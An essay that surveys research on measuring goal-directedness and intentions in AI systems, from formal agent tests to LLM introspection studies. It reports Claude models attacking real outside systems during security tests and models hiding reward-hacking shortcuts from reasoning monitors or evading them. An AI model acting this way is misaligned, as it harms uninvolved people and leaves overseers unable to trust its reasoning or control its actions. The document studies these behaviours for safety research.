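Several researchers have tried to define goal-directed behaviour precisely enough to calculate whether a system shows it. Their proposals are easiest to compare using one example, in which a mover starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the right-hand end. It goes right and reaches the cheese, but it could have been seeking the cheese or it could be something that always goes right.

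Laurent Orseau and colleagues, in *Agents and Devices* (2018), compare two kinds of explanation for how something moves. A device explanation gives a rule that directly specifies the action for each input. An agent explanation gives a goal and predicts the actions that would serve it. The observer calculates how likely the observed path is under each kind, averaging over many possible rules or goals, and then uses Bayes' rule to get the probability that the thing moving is an agent.

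Suppose the mover took five steps right, towards the cheese. Allowing for slips, the "seeks cheese" explanation predicts a step towards the cheese 90% of the time, and "always goes right" predicts a step right 90% of the time. Both give the path a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. An observer who started with equal odds on the two explanations still has equal odds, and a longer corridor wouldn't change them.

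The experimenter now moves the cheese to the left-hand end and puts the mover back in the middle. If it takes five steps left, the probability of that path is still 0.59 for a cheese seeker, but only 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, for a mover that heads right regardless of where the cheese is. The path is therefore about 59,000 times as likely if the mover is seeking cheese. Five steps right would favour the explanation that it heads right regardless by the same factor.

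A device could also follow a list that gives one step for each place the cheese might be. With two possible steps and 20 places, there are 2²⁰ such lists, about a million. Only one of them has the device step towards the cheese in all 20 cases, so if every list is equally likely, the probability of that result is about one in a million. If the device instead has the goal of getting the cheese and steps towards it 90% of the time, the probability is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. A goal can therefore be the better explanation even though some list would always fit.

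But a short rule, "step towards the smell of cheese", would also pass. To exclude it, the experimenter has to change how the mover's choices affect where it ends up, or how its position affects whether it gets the cheese, and check whether its way of choosing changes as well. This method comes from *Discovering Agents* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2023), which defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

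For example, the experimenter could reverse the floor, so that trying to step left carries the mover right.

| Mover | Cheese on the right | Cheese on the left | Cheese on the right, floor reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks cheese | Steps right | Steps left | Steps left, once it has learned about the floor |
| Always goes right | Steps right | Steps right | Steps right |
| Steps towards the smell | Steps right | Steps left | Steps right |

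Moving the cheese shows whether the mover simply always goes right, because such a mover will keep going right wherever the cheese is. A mover that follows the smell can be detected by reversing the floor, since it will keep stepping towards the cheese even though this carries it away.

The test is awkward to apply to AI because the mover needs a chance to learn about the change. A neural network that has finished training may keep stepping right on a reversed floor, even though it would have learned to step left if the floor had been reversed during training. One could then say that the network and its training process together are an agent by this criterion, but the finished network alone is not.

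Matt MacDermott and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), measure how well a goal predicts behaviour. The researcher picks a candidate goal and imagines something that pursues it imperfectly, adjusting the amount of error to fit the mover as closely as possible. The score is how much better this predicts the mover's steps than guessing at random does:

score = average of [log₂ P(step | goal) − log₂(1/n)]

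Here n is the number of steps available. When n is 2, the score ranges from 0 (the goal does not help predict the steps) to 1 (the goal predicts every step).

If the cheese is always on the right, a cheese seeker that steps the wrong way 10% of the time scores about 0.53 for the goal of getting cheese (0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2)). A mover that goes right 90% of the time, wherever the cheese is, gets the same score. If the cheese is on the left in half the trials, the seeker still scores 0.53, but the right-going mover scores 0 because it steps towards the cheese only half the time.

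However, the mover that always goes right scores 0.53 for the goal of reaching the right-hand end. The measure shows only that cheese isn't its goal, not that it has no goal. If any preference can count as a goal, even a stone can be described as achieving the goal of staying where it is. A score therefore means little unless the researcher limits which goals to consider before looking at the behaviour.

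In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to guide a mouse through mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse tended to go to the corner anyway. Anyone who had seen the mouse only in training would have said it wanted the cheese.

### How goal-directed are language models?

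A mover that badly wants the cheese but can't find its way will look aimless to an observer who counts only results. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

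The researchers asked eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to build towers from three, four or five simulated blocks, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model estimated a block's height when it had nothing else to do, then used a simulation to predict how tall its towers would be with that accuracy. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres, the model's towers averaged 17 and the predicted average was 18, the model would score 2/3.

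Most models fell short of a full score on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

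Everitt and colleagues tested these models in March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. A low score is also ambiguous. Developers may have trained a model to finish quickly, in which case it could be balancing speed against the assigned goal rather than pursuing that goal half-heartedly. A high score doesn't establish agency either, since a simple program that measured every block 50 times and stacked the two tallest would score about 1. The formula measures how fully a system pursues the goal it was given, and using it assumes that it makes sense to say the system pursues one.

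In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model's behaviour and examined its internal representations. Mario Giulianelli, who had co-written the critique of scheming research, led the work. The team gave GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI, text maps of 300 grids and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time, with ten attempts at each grid. All of its moves were optimal in grids without walls, compared with 67% in the most maze-like grids.

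The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start with the goal, which is much like moving the cheese. None of these changes made a significant difference to performance. If the original goals already lay in all directions, this is weaker evidence against a habit of going right than it seems, because the habit would help in as many grids as it hurt and would not show in the average. The perfect record in open grids is better evidence.

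Arghal and colleagues also added a key to the grid. The model fetched it and reached the goal every time a locked door blocked the way, but it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts when there was no door and the key was useless. Without a door, 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys in games are worth having, though an observer might equally say that it had a slight desire for keys.

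To find out how the model represented the map, the researchers trained a second, smaller network to reconstruct it from the model's internal activity. This network labelled about 70% of squares correctly and placed the model's position and the goal close to their true locations. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map would have been right on the reconstructed one. The researchers take this as a sign that many failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

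If the reconstructed map showed what the model believed, it would be expected to predict the model's moves better than the real map. Overall, it predicted them less well (about 82.5% against 87%). It did better than the real map when several candidate positions for the goal were allowed, but this also made more moves count as correct. In preliminary experiments, altering the model's internal activity at a single layer didn't change its moves. Altering every layer at once did, though only at certain points in the text. So the reconstructed map may contain information that the model holds but doesn't use in that form.

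Both studies test whether a model pursues a goal that somebody has just given it, not whether it might have goals of its own. A model with a hidden aim could also do well on these tests because doing well serves that aim. Arghal and colleagues cite work by Bellot and colleagues showing that behaviour reveals a system's goals only to a limited extent when its picture of the world may be wrong. For example, someone who walks away from the cheese may not want it, or may think it is in the other direction.

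### Agency as a licence

Some social scientists think that all these tests measure the wrong thing. In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and to things, in particular social settings, rather than a property that an individual system has more or less of. They adopt the term "social licensing" from the sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues, who study how people come to treat an AI system as an agent that can be held accountable for its actions. Some languages mark the doer of an action in their grammar, so anthropologists have a record of whom speakers regard as agents. Timaite and Castelle add that companies benefit from calling their products agents, because people may then blame the product.

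This is a good account of accountability. Whether a company can blame its software depends on laws and customs, so an experiment cannot settle it. But if the cheese moves and a system follows it, that remains true whatever anyone calls the system. The formal tests concern agency in the minimal sense of directing behaviour at a goal, while Timaite and Castelle are mostly concerned with who is accountable for what happens.

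Their view corrects an oversight. People give a language model its instructions, tools and limits, so what looks like the model's own persistence may come partly from how those people set up the task.

### Inferring intentions after an incident

Four of Anthropic's Claude models took harmful actions against real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercises. In July 2026, Anthropic said the models seemed to believe everything was simulated. When it assessed the incidents in September, it withdrew that explanation because it had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning, and it turned to evidence that didn't depend on that reasoning.

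The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only 1% of its steps. Anthropic infers that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing.

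Some of that gap is reasonable, since the original model had been told it was in a simulation and the fresh copies hadn't. But a sensible observer would eventually have given up the idea that it was in a simulation. If each sign is only twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, ten independent signs multiply the odds that the internet is real by about 1,000.

The researchers also returned to moments shortly before a harmful action, edited the model's most recent input, and let it continue from there. As with moving the cheese, they changed one fact to see whether the behaviour changed with it.

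| Model | What the researchers added | How often it went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the target was real | About 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the target was real | 0% by the original route |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Stronger signs that the target was real | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
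| Claude Opus 4.7 | An instruction forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The edits support this account, because its behaviour changed with evidence about permission but not with evidence about whether the target was real. Stronger signs that the target was real led Mythos 5 to write that it might be real more often, from about 11% of runs to 88%, but it went ahead just as often. Anthropic calls this recklessness, meaning that the model pursued its task even when that could do harm.

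Recklessness is different from wanting to cause harm, and the evidence that the models wanted to cause harm is poor. After the plain statement, Mythos 5 looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs, as one would expect if it was trying to finish the exercise. An unreleased research model lost its assigned target and moved on to real ones, but when researchers offered it a way to end the task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing the target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task eight times, but the command didn't work. In Davidson and Anscombe's terms, the models' actions seem to have been intentional as attempts to solve the exercise, but not as attacks on strangers.

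Even the plain statement may have worked without changing what Mythos 5 believed. When researchers reminded it which systems were within the exercise, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the latest text, but only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. It may have been responding to recent text rather than acting on a settled concern about real people.

Anthropic also looked for signs of belief inside Mythos 5. In 19% of the steps where the model described its surroundings as simulated, a tool that translates its internal activity into words described them as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can invent things. Its researchers also sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The assessment rests on seven runs, relies heavily on other AI models to classify the results, and comes from the company that made the models. The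 independent evaluator METR has agreed to investigate the same incidents.

A later case suggests that these inferences may not extend to every situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a different security test, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that UK AISI found the model continued even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no connection to the test, and that it often acknowledged the possible harm. One plain statement had been enough to turn it away in the earlier experiments, but they don't show that Mythos 5 stops whenever it knows that real people are involved. When Anthropic replayed the later test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83%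 of runs and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. All four models faced the same situation, so the situation can't fully explain what Mythos 5 did.

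## What an AI system's statements about its own intentions show

The models' statements about their situation misled Anthropic at first. Even people, who certainly have intentions, often give wrong answers about why they acted, though asking is still the obvious way to find out what someone meant to do and people rely on it with one another every day.

### Reasons people make up

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe asking 52 people in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

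In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some learned "ocean–moon", which the researchers hoped would make them answer "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Such pairs raised the share of intended answers from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that their mothers used Tide, or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. Even these reports were unreliable, because for some words far more students reported an effect than the pairs could have affected.

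Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, and that they are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. The best evidence came from 152 students who read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moved the readers were. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the effect, which was much the same as what those who hadn't read it predicted.

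These studies can't show how often people are wrong about their reasons, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected mistakes. Most of the influences they expected to work had no effect. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study doesn't show introspection to be untrustworthy, because that reading is wrong about what introspection is supposed to be about. A shopper might correctly report that the last pair felt smoothest without knowing that it felt smoothest because it came last.

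### Defending a choice one did not make

Choice-blindness experiments avoid some of this difficulty because the experimenter knows which photograph each person chose. In these experiments, people explain why they chose a photograph they had rejected. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces each and used a card trick to swap the chosen photograph for the rejected one in three of the pairs.

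Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. The figure was at most 26% when it included those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Participants were no better at noticing swaps between very different faces. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of real choices. Some participants gave reasons that could not have been their original ones, such as dark hair when they had chosen the blonde. Others described the face they had really picked, so some trace of the original choice could survive.

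*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) reports a similar effect with jam and tea, so the effect is not limited to attractive faces, which may be easy to confuse in memory. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the researchers replaced cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit.

The participants had made a choice and then explained a different one. A false account of an intention is therefore poor evidence that there was no intention. The same should hold for an AI system, which may have been pursuing a goal even if it misdescribes its reasons.

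### Asking a model whether it meant to say something

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's answer about its intentions depends on its internal state or only on the text of the conversation. Versions of Anthropic's Claude read a sentence and had to give the word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced the reply with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Claude usually said, correctly, that it was an accident.

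Lindsey then changed the model's internal activity before the forced word. To find a pattern that represented bread, Lindsey recorded the model's activity just before it answered a request to talk about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey added this pattern while the model was reading the sentence, without changing the text. Claude Opus 4.1 now tended to accept "bread" as its own word and made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

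Lindsey tested 50 combinations of sentence and word. Adding the pattern at certain depths in the network significantly reduced the share of replies calling the word an accident, with the largest drop slightly past the middle. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, nor did adding the right pattern only after the forced word, when the model was reading the question about it. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, though many other models showed it to some degree.

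A share measured over 50 combinations has a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points. Lindsey also compared models at the depth and strength that worked best for each, which makes the effect look larger than it would at a setting chosen in advance. Anthropic first announced the results in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

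The design resembles the I Spy experiment, which also planted a thought before an act the participant had not freely chosen. Wegner and Wheatley's conditions of priority and consistency seem to apply to Claude, since the planted concept has to come before the word and match it. Lindsey did not vary exclusivity, which an experimenter could do by telling the model that someone may have inserted words into its replies. In both experiments, the planted thought encourages the subject to claim agency it did not have.

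But anyone who knew what an I Spy participant had heard could have made the same inference about who stopped the cursor. A reader of Claude's conversation could not have inferred Claude's answer in this way, because the text before the question was identical whether or not Lindsey had planted the concept. Claude's answer therefore depended on an internal record that the reader lacks. Ordinarily this record would help Claude recognise words that somebody else had inserted into its response, as users sometimes do to get round a model's safeguards.

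It is less clear that the record is of an intention. Lindsey suggests that the model compares the word with its own earlier prediction of what it would say, which is an intention only in a weak sense. People who say the first word that comes to mind don't usually plan it either. The planted pattern may also have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" looked like a sensible answer. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, but a model could do that perfectly even if it misread what the sentence was about. A better test would insert an action, such as deleting a file, into the log of a long task and ask the model whether it had meant to do it.

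### Noticing a planted thought

In a separate experiment, Lindsey told models that someone might plant a thought in them and asked whether they noticed one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 noticed the thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials, before it had written anything that could give the answer away. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted thought.

If we treat zero false alarms in 100 as a rate of 0.5%, these figures give a d′ of about 1.7 and a c of about +1.7. Opus 4.1 could tell the two kinds of trial apart moderately well, but it was so biased towards answering "no" that it missed most planted thoughts. An observer with the same sensitivity and no bias would catch about 81% of them, but would also give false alarms on about 19% of trials without one. The true sensitivity is probably a little higher, because the 20% excludes trials in which the model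 detected something but named it wrongly.

Training affects this tendency. Lindsey also tested versions of the same models that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests, and some of these often reported planted thoughts when there were none. Training can therefore change how readily a model says it notices something without changing what there is to notice. The same may be true of how readily it says it has goals, which developers can encourage or discourage.

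In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the planted-thought experiment with large open models. The models could detect that something was unusual even when they couldn't reliably identify it, and their wrong answers tended to be common, concrete concepts. This is a real but narrow ability to report on an internal state. If this pattern carries over to intentions, a model might correctly report that it hadn't intended to say "bread" and still give a false account of what it had intended to say.

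Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, likewise found moderate detection and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was playing the assistant it had been trained to be. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so Lederman and Mahowald's work is the more independent check. The paper also cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa in which a little extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5%, and correct naming to 71.2%, for concepts not in the training. Macar and colleagues take this as a sign that models have more ability than they normally show, although the training may have created some of it.

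### Reporting a goal that researchers put there

These experiments concern single words, but goals last longer. Researchers can train a lasting preference into a model and then ask the model about it, so they know the right answer. Lindsey describes a study by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to make risky decisions described themselves as risk-seeking when asked. Plunkett and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to choose between options using a randomly generated weight for each feature. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately without having seen their own choices.

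When a model does this, its report is evidence of a preference that guides its choices. The model is not just repeating what people say about themselves, because no text in its original training mentions those weights. However, nobody had given these models a reason to hide their preferences, and a model with an aim its developers would object to might have a reason to hide it.

Researchers also disagree about whether models use introspection to predict their own behaviour. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict them, and inferred that each model had privileged access to itself. Song and colleagues replied that models predict any similar model well, and found no extra advantage when a model predicted itself. A model's predictions about itself can be useful even if it makes them without introspection.

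### Written reasoning as testimony

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text can misstate how the model reached its decision or leave things out. Lindsey notes that models can describe their own calculations inaccurately. A model might, for instance, reach a sum by combining a rough estimate with a separately computed last digit, then write that it carried the one, because that is how people explain addition.

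Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment from April 2025 in which Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers suggested by hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for them, much as the students had credited the Tide box.

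An explanation can omit a hint without being false. Exame also reports a July 2026 reply by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, which showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that did not mention the hint passed other measures of faithfulness. The low percentages therefore exaggerate how often the reasoning misleads, though someone trying to discover the hint would still have missed it.

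What an AI system says about its intentions also depends on the consequences of saying it. Google estimated the size of this effect by analysing an existing training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe the company's approach to such risks in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

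Anyone relying on the reasoning would have thought the model's behavior was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. It was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

Suppose that one solution in five uses a shortcut, and that the reasoning mentions a shortcut only when there is one. If the reasoning mentioned no shortcut, the chance that the model had taken one anyway would have been 2.7% at the start of Google's run and 8.3% by the end. An admission would have been just as convincing as before, because the penalty made admissions rarer without encouraging false ones.

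According to a passage quoted in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review by the blogger thezvi, Google now avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. The review notes that Argon can often evade such monitors when it has a motive, but does worse on hard tasks while evading them. Written reasoning may therefore be better evidence of a model's intentions when a task is so hard that the model needs to write its steps down.

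*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the model's written reasoning) and points out that misleading reasoning could make a deliberate act look unintended. This is a reason for caution about Mythos 5, which kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. "This is only a simulation" could be a sincere mistake, or a phrase that training had favoured because it let the model carry on.

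A model's statement about its intentions is most useful as a prediction that researchers can test. If a model says it deleted some files to free up disk space, researchers can rerun the task from just before the deletion, with plenty of disk space available, and see whether the model still deletes them. If it does, the stated reason was probably wrong, and they can change something else, such as what the files contain.
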